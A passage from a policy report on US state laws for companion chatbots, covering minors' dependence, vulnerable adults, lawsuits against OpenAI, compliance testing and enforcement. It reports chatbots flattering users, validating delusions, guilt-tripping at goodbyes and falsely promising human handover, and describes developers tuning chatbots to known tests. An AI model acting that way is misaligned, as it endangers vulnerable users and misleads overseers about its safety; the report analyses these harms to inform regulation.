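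These accounts make the mechanisms plausible, but they can't show how common dependence is. The search favoured posts that combined attachment with distress, and the software that extracted quotations was set to prioritise dependence. A language model also guessed which posts came from 13- to 17-year-olds, and nobody could verify any writer's age. In a test on 1,000 posts, about 95% of those it labelled as teenage matched the reference labels, but it missed about a quarter of the teenage posts.

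Agarwal and colleagues drew on 248,830 posts and found 11,245 benefits and 10,852 harms. When a chatbot acted as a romantic partner, 38% of cases involved using it to manage moods and 15% involved strong attachment. Surprisingly, reports of disrupted lives were more typical of chatbots acting as coaches (25%) or guardians (19%). The chatbots may not have caused the disruption, since people whose lives are already in disorder may look for a coach. Still, the result suggests that a rule aimed only at romance would miss many of the reported problems. Nearly two-thirds of the posts came from a forum about Replika, which presents itself as an app for adults.

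Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, collected 2,428 posts from two forums and found that difficulties with self-control were the most common theme. This is to be expected, since one of the forums is r/ChatbotAddiction.

### New York's six relational features

New York's S9051B regulates these mechanisms most directly. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* reports that Governor Hochul presented it as building on the state's law against addictive social media feeds. Six of the twelve features in the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) concern the relationship between chatbot and user. A tester can check for each by posing as a teenager in scripted conversations, repeating them many times because replies vary, and having people review a sample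 of the results.

**Claimed humanity or emotion.** The law covers outputs suggesting that the chatbot is a real or fictional character that is "human, alive, or experiences human emotions". An engineer would remove human backstories from personas and retrain the model to stop writing things like "I missed you". A tester would ask the chatbot what it did at the weekend, both at the start and after an hour of role-play, and count the replies in which it claims to have done something. Read strictly, the clause stops a chatbot from playing Juliet for a pupil, though it could probably still write Juliet's lines as part of a scene. The clause might also prohibit "I'm happy to help", though no sensible regulator would pursue that.

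**Claimed relationships.** A chatbot may not state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with a minor, or that it is an authority figure. This rule covers much more than romance, and the findings on coaches and guardians give it some support. The engineer would delete labels such as "best friend" and "life coach" from the character menu and train the model to decline such roles politely. Children often assign the role themselves, so the tester should write "you're my best friend, right?" and see whether the chatbot accepts. Reviewers should also look for implied claims, such as a remark about everything the chatbot and the child have been through together.

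**Opinions and emotional appeals.** The ban on personal opinions applies even when the child asks for one. An engineer can have the chatbot explain what critics admired in a film instead of saying which film it prefers. To prevent emotional appeals, the operator could have a separate program recognise a farewell and send a short, friendly reply that ends the conversation. The tester would say goodbye in dozens of ways and flag any reply that expresses hurt, asks another question or hints at a secret. Advice is more difficult because it can resemble a personal opinion. If a bullied child asks whether to tell her mother, the chatbot should encourage her to do so, and it would help if the attorney general confirmed that this is not a personal opinion.

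Developers can reduce flattery and sycophancy mainly through training, by having scorers mark down unearned praise and by giving users' approval less weight. To check the result, a tester can submit the same mediocre poem twice, once as the child's own and once as a stranger's, and compare the praise. The tester can also insist on a wrong answer to a sum and see whether the chatbot agrees.

To keep the chatbot from asking about feelings unprompted, an engineer would remove greetings that ask how the user feels and stop the model from adding emotional questions to practical answers. A tester would hold conversations only about homework and check the replies for such questions.

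This clause conflicts with good crisis practice. The support workers who helped Peart and colleagues wanted chatbots to respond to passing signs of distress, and the natural response is to ask how things are going. In New York, that question might go "beyond a direct response to a user prompt". The new law leaves the state's 2025 crisis-protocol law intact, which helps an operator if a child has expressed suicidal thoughts. It is unclear whether it helps if she has only hinted at them. The attorney general should make an exception for questions prompted by signs of distress.

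**Earlier disclosures.** A chatbot may not use information about a minor's health, wellbeing or personal matters that it acquired more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. The operator needs to store this information separately from other data, such as the algebra topics a pupil has covered, and delete or block it when the session ends or after twelve hours, whichever comes first. A tester can mention a quarrel with a cousin called Priya, open a new session and check whether the chatbot mentions her. Inspecting the text that the operator's software adds to the new conversation is more reliable, because a stored note can influence a reply that never mentions it.

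The clause covers the bedtime question about the girl's friends, but it might also cover a safety program that recalls that a child was suicidal the day before. The clause lacks California's exception for safety information. An operator could argue that the 2025 law requires it to detect suicidal thoughts and that the new law does not override that requirement. A child's safety should not depend on that argument, and a regulation could settle the question.

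### Colorado's and California's approaches

Colorado's act targets responses that simulate emotional dependence. Taken literally, that phrase would cover only a chatbot pretending to need the child, though chatbots can make a child dependent on them in other ways. The April version of the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026) gave examples that included claims to be human and romantic role-play between an adult and a minor.

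The Colorado Department of Law would read the phrase more broadly. In its draft rules, it asks whether the operator has tested for secrecy, for claims that the chatbot alone understands the child, and for expressions of "loneliness, abandonment, guilt, or emotional distress" that keep the child talking. This list matches the experimental evidence on goodbyes better than the other two states' laws do, because it describes the manipulation itself.

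California relies more on defaults. Adam's Law, as published on GovBuddy, also requires reasonable measures against output that, among other things, discourages breaks, asks for purchases to keep the relationship going or encourages users to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. When these measures fail, the law's default settings still limit the danger.

| Feature | New York | Colorado, including draft rules | California, Adam's Law |
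|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed humanity or feelings | Banned | Reasonable measures against claims to be human | Reasonable measures against claims to be human, conscious or capable of emotion |
| Claimed relationship | Any personal, professional or authority role banned | Reasonable measures against claims to be the child's main or only relationship | Reasonable measures against romantic interest or a claimed special understanding |
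| Praise | All flattery and sycophancy banned | No specific limit | Reasonable measures against praise out of proportion to the context |
| Memory of confidences | Nothing from earlier sessions or over 12 hours old | Off by default; the minor can switch it on | Off by default; only a parent can switch it on |
| Notifications | No specific limit | No specific limit | Off by default; only a parent can switch them on |

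In the row on memory, the states differ on who should decide. Colorado would let a 15-year-old choose, California leaves the choice to her parents, and New York lets neither choose. California's approach seems the most sensible for younger children. It is harder on a 15-year-old whose parents will never link an account, because her settings can't change at all. Colorado's approach suits her better, but it leaves the decision to the person most attached to the chatbot.

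### What happened with GPT-4o

A company can make a chatbot sycophantic unintentionally, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine had used. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT markedly more flattering, and users soon posted examples of it praising foolish or dangerous plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in trials with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt that its manner was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. An operator that judges success by user approval will tend to make its chatbot more sycophantic, as one would expect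 from the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, so it needs a separate test for sycophancy that can block a release.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored the old model for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about two weeks after announcing the date. OpenAI said that by then only 0.1% of users chose it each day. On a service of ChatGPT's size that is still hundreds of thousands of people, and the protests resumed.

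The protests are good evidence that users were attached to GPT-4o. Many protesters said it had helped them, so the protests are poor evidence that using it was harmful, but the distress at losing it was real. Namvarpour and colleagues report similar grief after platform changes and outages, and recommend that operators let people keep their histories and support them in leaving.

New York's law could cause the same distress among children. On 1 January 2027, a teenager there may open an app and find that a character she has talked to for a year has no memory of her and will not call her a friend. Levy notes that courts can also have a chatbot shut down for violations. Operators should warn young users in advance, in the company's voice rather than the character's, let them save their conversations, and reduce the relational features over several weeks. Character.AI took a similar approach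 when it limited minors' time in open-ended chat before excluding them from it. The New York law does not prevent operators from starting these steps in December.

### Does warmth help, and can anyone measure flattery?

Some teenagers, such as a gay boy in a hostile family, have nobody else to talk to. The comfort that Namvarpour and colleagues describe may matter a great deal to them, and the trials in adults suggest that chatbots do bring immediate relief. Even the state branch of the National Alliance on Mental Illness, which supports New York's bill, says in the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots* that some AI tools can help when people use them responsibly.

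A chatbot can be kind without claiming to love a user. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *I am here for you*, showed 284 adolescents aged 11 to 15 two versions of a chatbot's reply to an everyday social problem, one written like a devoted friend and the other open about being a machine. More of the adolescents preferred the friend, and those who did had worse relationships with family and peers and more stress and anxiety. Yet the adolescents rated the two versions about equally helpful. They only read transcripts, so the study can't show what months of use would do, but it suggests that claims of friendship appeal most to the children who are most at risk, without making the advice more useful.

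Under New York's law, the isolated boy would still have to explain his family again every evening, because the chatbot can't retain what he discloses, and he may give up. This is a good argument for allowing chatbots a limited memory of older teenagers' conversations, with strong safeguards, as California does for 16- and 17-year-olds. It doesn't justify letting chatbots make them feel guilty for leaving at bedtime.

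A tester can measure flattery across many replies, though not reliably in one. Suppose experienced teachers give an essay 6 out of 10. The tester submits it 200 times, telling the chatbot 100 times that the pupil wrote it and is proud of it, and 100 times that a stranger wrote it. If the marks average 8.0 for the pupil and 6.3 for the stranger, the gap of 1.7 must come from what the chatbot was told, because the essay never changed. The tester can repeat this after each update and set a limit on the gap.

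A single compliment is harder to judge, because two careful teachers could disagree about whether the pupil had earned it. The objection is therefore weak against California, which asks operators to take reasonable measures against disproportionate praise. Operators can use such tests to show that they did. The objection is stronger against New York, where one flattering output may be a violation. The attorney general could fix this by defining a violation as a measured pattern, such as praise that increases when the child says the work is her own. This would also make the ban easier to defend against a likely free-speech challenge.

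## What is owed to vulnerable adults

No fact comparable to a date of birth shows whether an adult is vulnerable. Michael Lines first used ChatGPT in August 2023, to request a light-hearted poem about a pizzeria. For months afterwards he used it once or twice a month, for meal plans and powerlifting. Doctors diagnosed his bipolar disorder in 2024, so he could not have reported the diagnosis at sign-up even if OpenAI had asked about his health. By March 2025, according to Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), he was in a manic episode and believed he was Jesus Christ.

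An operator cannot identify vulnerable adults when they sign up, the way it can try to identify minors. Many people with bipolar disorder are well for long periods between episodes. During mania, they may have racing thoughts, high energy, little need for sleep and sometimes delusions. Other adults become vulnerable after a death or a divorce and then recover. Many never mention their vulnerability to a chatbot, and no document could confirm it if they did.

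### What adult users and their families allege

Six of the seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI in November 2025 were on behalf of adults, and four of the seven users had died by suicide (Fortune, 2025). The coordinated proceeding in San Francisco had grown to 33 suits by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI's legal responsibility remains undecided in all the cases below.

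Zane Shamblin, 23, died by suicide in mid-2025 after a four-hour conversation with ChatGPT. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), his parents allege in their complaint that ChatGPT encouraged him to withdraw from other people, kept talking to him when it should have refused or ended the conversation, and displayed a message about handing him over to a human when no human was there. A false handover message would be the easiest of these failures to fix. It is also dangerous, because someone who thinks help is coming has less reason to call for it. The case is pending in the coordinated proceeding.

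Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in August 2025. His estate alleges that ChatGPT told him he was not crazy and convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The alleged defect is a design that flatters and validates users even when, like Soelberg, they have paranoid beliefs. His estate and his mother's are both still suing OpenAI.

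Michael Lines, now 34, survived a suicide attempt in March 2025 and sued on 1 July 2026. He had told ChatGPT about his diagnosis and medication. He alleges that ChatGPT, through its memory and sycophancy, used this information to keep him talking, that its human-like warmth made him dependent, and that nothing stopped the conversation when he became suicidal. ChatGPT allegedly treated his fear that he was deluded as part of a spiritual calling and later spoke to him as God. The suit is pending. OpenAI has responded that it trains its models to direct people who express thoughts of self-harm to real-world help, according to Dunya News' *California man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT worsened his mental illness* (2026).

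In October 2026 two more adults, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, sued over what their lawyers call AI-induced psychosis. According to a press release from Tech Justice Law (2026), Hill had longed to communicate with a loved one who had died, and Works had wanted an authoritative source of information. Both are recovering, and their suits are pending.

These accounts do not show how often chatbots cause or worsen delusions. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of its weekly users, or about 560,000 of 800 million people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, although Lines's complaint gives the figure as 800,000. Lines also says that more than 80 million people worldwide, about 1% of humanity, have bipolar disorder or schizophrenia. If ChatGPT's users are typical, about 8 million of them have one of these conditions, and 560,000 showing signs in a week would be unsurprising even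 if ChatGPT had no effect on them.

It is difficult for Lines to argue that ChatGPT started his illness, because he had a manic episode on a flight in February 2025, three weeks before he told ChatGPT he believed he was the "son of man". His better argument is that ChatGPT prolonged and deepened the episode. In October 2025, after OpenAI changed how ChatGPT handled sensitive conversations, the same model declined to play a divine being for him, which is useful evidence that a safer design was feasible.

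### What the law gives adults now

The crisis protocols and AI disclosures in the state laws protect adults as well as minors. Several of the laws extend the protocols beyond self-harm to severe emotional crises or violence towards others, according to Tobey and colleagues. A protocol that covered violence might have applied to Soelberg if he had said he intended to hurt his mother. Adults can also bring the product liability and negligence claims described earlier, and state attorneys general can protect them through consumer law. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states suing OpenAI cite encouragement of paranoia and delusions as an example of harm.

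Few laws limit attachment between adults and chatbots. New York's ban on flattery and California's default limits on memory protect only minors, so an operator that has established a user's age can legally give a 19-year-old a companion that flatters them and remembers everything. Crisis protocols also may not cover mania, because a user who believes God has chosen him may feel happier than ever and say nothing about suicide.

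### Chatbots that pose as therapists

In 2025, three states passed laws restricting therapy chatbots, which appeal to distressed adults. Utah regulates how these chatbots operate, Nevada regulates what companies may offer and claim, and Illinois reserves therapy for licensed people.

| State | What the law forbids |
|---|---|
| Utah | Running a mental health chatbot without disclosing that it is AI; selling users' health information; using what they say to target advertising |
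| Nevada | Claiming that an AI system can provide professional mental health care; offering one programmed to provide it |
| Illinois | Offering or advertising AI therapy; letting AI conduct therapeutic conversations, even for a licensed therapist |
| California | Using terms, in advertising or in the chatbot itself, that imply care from a licensed person |
| Colorado (from 2027) | Certain claims to be, or to do the work of, licensed professionals, including dietitians and lawyers |

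Nevada and Illinois still let therapists use AI for administrative work such as scheduling. Tobey and colleagues list later laws in Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont, which cover only chatbots designed for mental health care or presented as able to provide it. Several of the companion chatbot laws also bar claims that a chatbot can provide such care.

A false credential is worth banning because people tell a therapist things they would not tell a stranger, and they follow the advice. But in the Singapore study described earlier, Character.AI's "best friend" did almost as badly as its "therapist". An operator could therefore comply with a law on professional titles by renaming the character, and most of the danger would remain. These laws would also not have prevented the worst of what Lines describes, which involved a chatbot in the role of God, because they cover only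 licensed professions.

Lines nevertheless relies on licensing law for one of his claims. In California, breaking a safety statute can create a presumption of negligence. He cites the state's law on AI and health licences, but it took effect in January 2026, nine months after his suicide attempt. He also cites the older ban on practising medicine without a licence, and says ChatGPT explained his nerve pain and advised him on medication for it. That ban was already in force, but he would still have to connect the medical advice to his injuries, and most of his account concerns religious delusions.

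Illinois's approach disadvantages adults who cannot afford a therapist or face a long wait for one. In March 2025 researchers at Dartmouth College reported a randomised trial in which Therabot, a therapy chatbot they had built, reduced adults' symptoms of depression and anxiety more than staying on a waiting list did. Utah's approach allows a tested product of this kind, and seems the better model if the state also requires evidence that the product is safe and works.

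### Three kinds of protection, applied to two people

In a hypothetical case, a 62-year-old woman whose husband died in the spring wants a companion chatbot that remembers her stories about him and the date of their anniversary. A 30-year-old man using the same app has slept three hours a night for a week, is spending his savings, and tells the chatbot that he has a mission to save the world. Neither has told the operator anything about their health.

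A legislature could give both of them the protections that New York gives minors. This would help the man immediately, without anyone having to notice that he was ill. The chatbot could not flatter him about his mission or carry his revelations over from one conversation to the next. But the widow would lose the memory feature she came for, and would have to tell the chatbot every evening that her husband was dead.

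Some protections, however, would take very little away from her. She loses nothing of value if the chatbot doesn't make her feel guilty for going to bed or confirm any user's belief that a relative is plotting against them. It can also remember her husband without claiming to be him or to pass on messages from him. That difference matters, as Hill's suit suggests, because a chatbot that claims to speak for the dead is telling a grieving person something false.

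A second approach is to add protections when a conversation shows signs of distress. According to the complaint, Lines had not been religious, but he began asking about scripture more and more often, and his messages became incoherent. The change from his usual behaviour was a better sign than the religious language itself, because a filter for religious language would have flagged millions of devout people. Software can detect such a change only if it retains something about how the user used to write. Brinsa notes in *Personalization Gave a Delusion Somewhere to Grow* that retaining this information can also preserve a distorted account of reality, and argues that a crisis banner cannot undo weeks of reinforcement.

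Most alerts would be false here too. OpenAI's estimate implies that about 700 in every million users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. A detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 630 of these people and 9,993 others, so about 6% of its alerts would be right. The first response should therefore do little harm to people flagged by mistake. The chatbot could stop building on the man's belief, ask how he has been sleeping, and suggest that he talk to someone he trusts. The operator could also pause notifications and stop feeding notes about the mission into new conversations.

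The widow might trigger the same system by writing that she wants to be with her husband again. A gentle question and a crisis number would be appropriate, but erasing her stories about him would be cruel. Lines asks the court to order ChatGPT to end conversations automatically when users discuss self-harm or suicide methods. If an operator defined those discussions broadly, the widow could lose her companion for admitting how bad she felt.

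The third approach is to warn adults and leave the choice to them. This suits the widow well, provided she is warned that the company may change or withdraw the companion, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but it is a poor fit for the man because mania impairs the judgement needed to heed a warning. Lines argues that a proper warning would have helped him cut down and encouraged his family to monitor his use. That is more plausible for the months when he was well than for the weeks when he had the delusion that he was Jesus.

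The man's choices could protect him better if he made them in advance. Some psychiatric patients already write directives stating the treatment they want if they become too ill to decide. An operator could offer something similar. In a calm month, the man could list his early warning signs, name a friend to contact and choose which features should switch off, with a delay before he could reverse any of these decisions.

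But neither a warning nor an advance choice protects someone like Suzanne Adams, who had no say in her son's settings. Many people also have their first manic episode before any diagnosis, so operators should not leave the most basic protections to choice. Every adult should get a chatbot that does not endorse delusions, manipulate people who say goodbye or promise human help that isn't coming. Signs of distress can justify temporary limits on memory and notifications. Otherwise, adults should be free to decide how warm a companion is and how much it remembers.

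### Autonomy, privacy and disability

Adults are entitled to comforts that other people think foolish, and the law lets them take much greater risks than talking to a machine. This is a good argument against taking away the widow's companion. It is a much weaker defence of a chatbot that encourages a manic man's delusions, because he would probably object himself once he recovered, as Lines did. *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user’s brush with death* (So, 2026) quotes a statement in which Lines said his chat logs made it clear that the AI had exacerbated the episode.

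Privacy is a more serious problem for protections that depend on signs of distress. To find the 700 people in a million, the operator has to look for symptoms of mental illness in everyone's conversations, including those of people who have deliberately told no one. The operator can address much of this objection by having software change the reply during the conversation, without adding a health label to the account or involving staff. This approach cannot detect a change over several weeks, so the operator should ask users whether they want longer-term monitoring.

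Lines's complaint accuses OpenAI of building a psychiatric profile of him and of failing to protect him when it knew he was ill. These accusations are compatible because he objects to how OpenAI allegedly used the information. A rule could let operators use signs of illness to protect a user but not to increase engagement.

Disability law could help either side. California requires businesses to serve disabled people on full and equal terms, and Lines argues that OpenAI gave him an inferior and dangerous product because of his disability. According to So, the groups representing him call his complaint the first to focus on OpenAI's effect on disabled people. But none of his seven legal claims is for disability discrimination, so the court may never rule on that argument.

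If an operator restricted everyone who mentioned bipolar disorder, a woman who had been stable for ten years would get a worse product than her neighbour because she had been honest, and other users would learn to hide their diagnoses. Operators should respond to what is happening in a conversation, whether or not the user has disclosed a diagnosis. Federal disability law is a useful precedent because it requires businesses to make reasonable modifications for disabled customers but does not require the customers to accept them. If an operator offered advance settings to every adult, nobody would have to prove an illness to use them or explain why they had declined.

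## Testing, documenting and enforcing compliance

Regulators never see most of the conversations these laws govern, so operators must keep up-to-date evidence that their safeguards work. California's Adam's Law has the fullest list of what evidence to produce, and Colorado's draft rules show how an enforcer might judge it.

### The record an operator has to build

Suppose the operator of a homework assistant wants to switch on persistent memory for 16- and 17-year-olds, which California allows with effective controls. The operator should first assess the risks. One is that the assistant will use what a student confided months earlier to present itself as her only confidant. The operator should record how likely and how serious this is and what will prevent it, such as keeping personal disclosures out of the stored notes.

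From July 2027, Adam's Law requires an assessment of this kind before an operator releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. According to the digest that CalMatters publishes, the assessment must summarise the results of "any evaluation" of each harm the law covers. An operator that has run no evaluations could argue that it has nothing to summarise, but would then struggle to show that it took reasonable measures.

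Next, the operator tests the version students will use, with its filters and system prompt in place. It also publishes a child safety policy. The policy has legal consequences beyond Adam's Law, because an enforcer can treat a false statement in it as deception.

After release, the operator has to keep looking for failures by repeating its tests, following up complaints and reviewing a sample of flagged conversations. For each failure, it should record when it learned of the problem, what it changed, and whether the change worked in new conversations. The dates matter in court because a log of warnings that nobody acted on is strong evidence of carelessness.

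A substantial change to the chatbot starts the process again. An early version of the bill required a new assessment every year, but the final digest mentions only new and substantially modified chatbots. A product already on the market in July 2027 might therefore go unassessed until its operator changes it. Replacing the model should count as a substantial modification, and if it does, few products will go unassessed for long. A new system prompt can change a chatbot's behaviour just as much, so operators would do better to judge a change by its effect in tests than by how much code changed.

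### What Colorado would count as reasonable

Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act doesn't require the attorney general to write rules. The office chose to do so to clarify operators' obligations, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. It published a first draft on 11 August 2026, revised it on 6 October and held a public hearing on 26 October, when the rules were still a draft. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote that the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, expected the final version only shortly before the rules take effect on 1 January 2027. Operators should check the final wording before relying on any detail of the August draft.

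That draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), lists factors for each of the Act's two standards. For sexual content, where operators must take "technically feasible" measures, the office would consider whether other companies already use comparable safeguards and whether technology on the market could substantially reduce the risk. If the best safeguard isn't available, it would consider alternatives, including not releasing the chatbot. An operator claiming it could do no more would need documents showing which other measures it considered and why they were not feasible.

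For simulated emotional dependence, where the standard is "reasonable measures", the office would look at four things:

- whether the operator periodically tested its safeguards in realistic scenarios involving minors;
- whether the safeguards still worked after updates and new features;
- whether it monitored the chatbot effectively and acted on users' reports;
- whether it promptly fixed the weaknesses it found.

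Suppose the homework assistant tells students to keep their chats secret in 3 of 500 test conversations. The operator retrains it, finds no such replies in 500 new conversations, and repeats the test after the next update. The operator would have a good case under the draft despite the first result, while a competitor that ran the same test and filed the result but changed nothing would have a poor one.

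Wilson (2026) reports in *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado* that some parents think the Act's wording leaves too much to the companies. The draft partly addresses this criticism, because an operator cannot simply declare its own precautions sufficient. But it sets no maximum failure rate, and comparing an operator with the rest of the industry achieves little if the whole industry does badly.

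Businesses have the opposite complaint. The attorney general's office promised to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw points out that the promise is not binding and asks for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear. The objection has some force because Phil Weiser, the attorney general who made the promise, ran for governor in November, and a successor takes office in January.

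The Act also requires an annual report, which may prove to be the most useful part of Colorado's system. Under the August draft, an operator would have to report how many times its chatbot referred users to a crisis service, the total number of conversations, and the share of referrals that involved a real risk of suicide or self-harm. The office could demand the underlying records, and the operator would have 30 days to produce them.

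The share of referrals that are correct could mislead readers if reported alone. In the earlier example of a million users, only 12% of the detector's referrals were correct, although it found 1,350 of the 1,500 people at risk. A detector that reacted only to the most blatant statements might refer 300 of the 1,500 and only 15 people who were not at risk. Its referrals would be 95% correct, but it would miss 1,200 people at risk. Under the draft, operators would describe how they find missed cases but could choose their own measures of reliability. The final rules should require an estimate of the share of people at risk whom the detector misses.

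They should also correct a date in the August draft, which requires the first report by 1 July 2027 but has it cover all of 2027.

### A test plan for self-harm disclosures

Before testing how its assistant handles disclosures of self-harm, an operator has to define a failure. It might count any conversation in which the assistant gives no crisis referral, encourages self-harm or discourages a student from telling an adult. It might then run 300 simulated disclosures and find no failures.

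If a chatbot's true failure rate is *p* and the test conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 conversations is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For a rate of 1%, that chance is about 4.9%. An operator who sees no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. When there are no failures, dividing three by the number of conversations gives approximately the same limit.

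A 1% failure rate across 100,000 real disclosures means that 1,000 people get a bad reply when they say they are in danger. The true number may be much smaller, but the test can't establish that. If the rate were 0.5%, there would be 500 failures, and 300 tests would still find no failures about 22% of the time.

| Independent tests, no failures | Failure rate supported (95% confidence) | Failures still possible in 100,000 disclosures |
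|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | Below about 1% | Up to 1,000 |
| 3,000 | Below about 0.1% | Up to 100 |
| 30,000 | Below about 0.01% | Up to 10 |

Software can run 30,000 conversations fairly cheaply, but making them independent is harder. If the operator invents six students and runs 50 conversations with each, the 50 will resemble one another, and a chatbot that handles one of them well will probably handle the rest well too. Statisticians account for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of conversations per student and *ρ* measures how alike their results are, from 0 to 1. With *m* = 50 and a modest *ρ* of 0.1, the 300 conversations provide about as much information as 51 independent ones. That supports a claim that the failure rate is below about 6%, which allows up to 6,000 failures in 100,000 disclosures.

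Liao and colleagues used a similar structure in the Singapore study described earlier, holding 120 conversations with each chatbot, all based on the same six people. That was enough to distinguish very bad products from fairly good ones, but nobody could use such a sample to certify that a chatbot fails less than 1% of the time.

Simulated users also differ from real ones. A language model playing a distressed teenager may explain her feelings more clearly than a real teenager would. In pilot tests by Liao and colleagues, most simulated conversations had settled into a pattern by about 15 turns, so the researchers stopped at 20. A real user may talk to the same character for months. The grader makes mistakes too. If it catches only 80% of failures, finding none in 300 independent tests supports a failure rate below 1.25%, not 1%.

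A better plan would use hundreds of scenarios from many writers, including people who work with teenagers. It would cover open disclosures, hints, disclosures presented as fiction, and disclosures that come late in a long conversation. Results would be reported separately for each kind. This may take more tests than operators expect. If 300 conversations cover six kinds of disclosure equally, each kind gets only 50, and the operator can conclude at best that its failure rate is below about 6%. To support a rate below 1% for every kind, the operator would need 300 conversations of each, or 1,800 in all.

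The operator should also decide in advance which results would block the release. People should read a random sample of the conversations the software passed, as well as the ones it failed. After release, the operator can compare its simulations with a sample of real disclosures, with names removed, and write new scenarios for whatever the simulations left out.

### How compliance on paper goes wrong

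Testing only single messages is the easiest way to get a good result. In the London study, such a test would have missed GPT-5.5's weakness with signs of distress scattered across messages. An operator that reports only the single-message score leaves out much of the danger, even if the score is accurate.

Developers can also tune a chatbot to a test they know. Liao and colleagues have published their conversations and code, which lets other researchers check their work but also lets a developer train on the same material. The score would then rise even if the chatbot treated real users no better. Keeping some scenarios away from the engineers helps, but only if the operator doesn't keep repeating the test until the chatbot passes. A chatbot that fails in 1% of conversations has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent ones without a failure. Over 14 such attempts, each with new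 conversations, it has about an even chance of passing at least once. Auditors should therefore ask to see every test the operator ran.

Operators will normally pay for their own audits, and an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Adam's Law requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. This should deter lying, but an honest auditor can still choose easy tests. According to the digest published by CalMatters, the audit report describes whether the operator has set up and followed policies to comply with the law, so an operator with a weak policy might pass by following it.

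Earlier versions of the bill would have exposed lenient audits to more scrutiny. They required auditors to send every report to the attorney general within 90 days, and the attorney general to publish an annual report on the audits. In the final version, the attorney general can obtain an audit report only for cause and must keep it confidential. Parents will have no official way to compare products, and an auditor that approves everything may escape notice for years. According to a California Legislature analysis, the May 2026 version required the attorney general to write standards for auditors' independence and eligibility. Such standards would help most if they stopped operators from dismissing an auditor over a bad result.

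Updates can undo a fix that once worked. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o passed its standard evaluations because none of them tested for sycophancy. Companies also update companion apps without publishing version numbers, so a researcher may report a failure in a version that no longer exists, or a regulator may rely on a good result that no longer applies. Operators can prevent much of this by turning every failure they find into a permanent test, running all these tests before each release, and recording the version with each result.

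### Who enforces the duties

| Enforcer | Usual legal basis | What it can obtain | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| State attorneys general | Chatbot laws; general consumer-protection laws | Court orders, penalties, money for consumers | Each acts for one state |
| Private plaintiffs | Product liability, negligence, some chatbot laws | Damages, sometimes court orders | They usually have to prove that the operator harmed them |
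| Federal Trade Commission | The federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices; COPPA | Nationwide orders; penalties for breaking an order or COPPA | Usually no penalty for a first unfair or deceptive practice |

Attorneys general can act earliest. New York's attorney general can sue an operator that "is about to" break the state's new law on companion chatbots for minors, even before any child has used the product. Families usually have to wait for an injury before suing, but they can pursue cases that officials neglect.

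The New York law allows civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation but does not define what counts as a single violation. Suppose an assistant flatters 1,000 minors 20 times each. If the defective feature is one violation, the maximum penalty is $25,000, a negligible sum for a large company. If each child counts separately, the maximum is $25 million, and if each reply counts, it is $500 million.

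The law, as published by the New York State Senate, makes it unlawful "to provide unsafe AI companion features to a covered user". Counting violations by user fits those words best, because the offence is providing the feature. The law defines the features by their outputs, so a state lawyer could argue for counting every reply, but the outputs only identify which features are forbidden. Under any of these counts, $25,000 is a maximum, so a judge could impose much less on an operator that found the problem itself and fixed it quickly.

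Besides the penalty, the attorney general can seek damages, refunds and the operator's profits from the violation. A court can also make affiliated companies pay if they structured themselves to avoid liability unreasonably.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into how companion chatbots affect children and teenagers. It ordered seven companies (Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI) to explain how they tested for harm before and after release, made money from engagement and enforced their age limits. The commission issued the orders under its power to study industries, so they did not accuse any company of breaking the law, but the commission can use what it learns in later cases.

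A year later, in October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation of possible consumer-protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

### The states' suits against OpenAI

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. The eight states coordinated their suits and share the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints. Nine state courts may now consider many of the same claims in parallel and could reach different answers.

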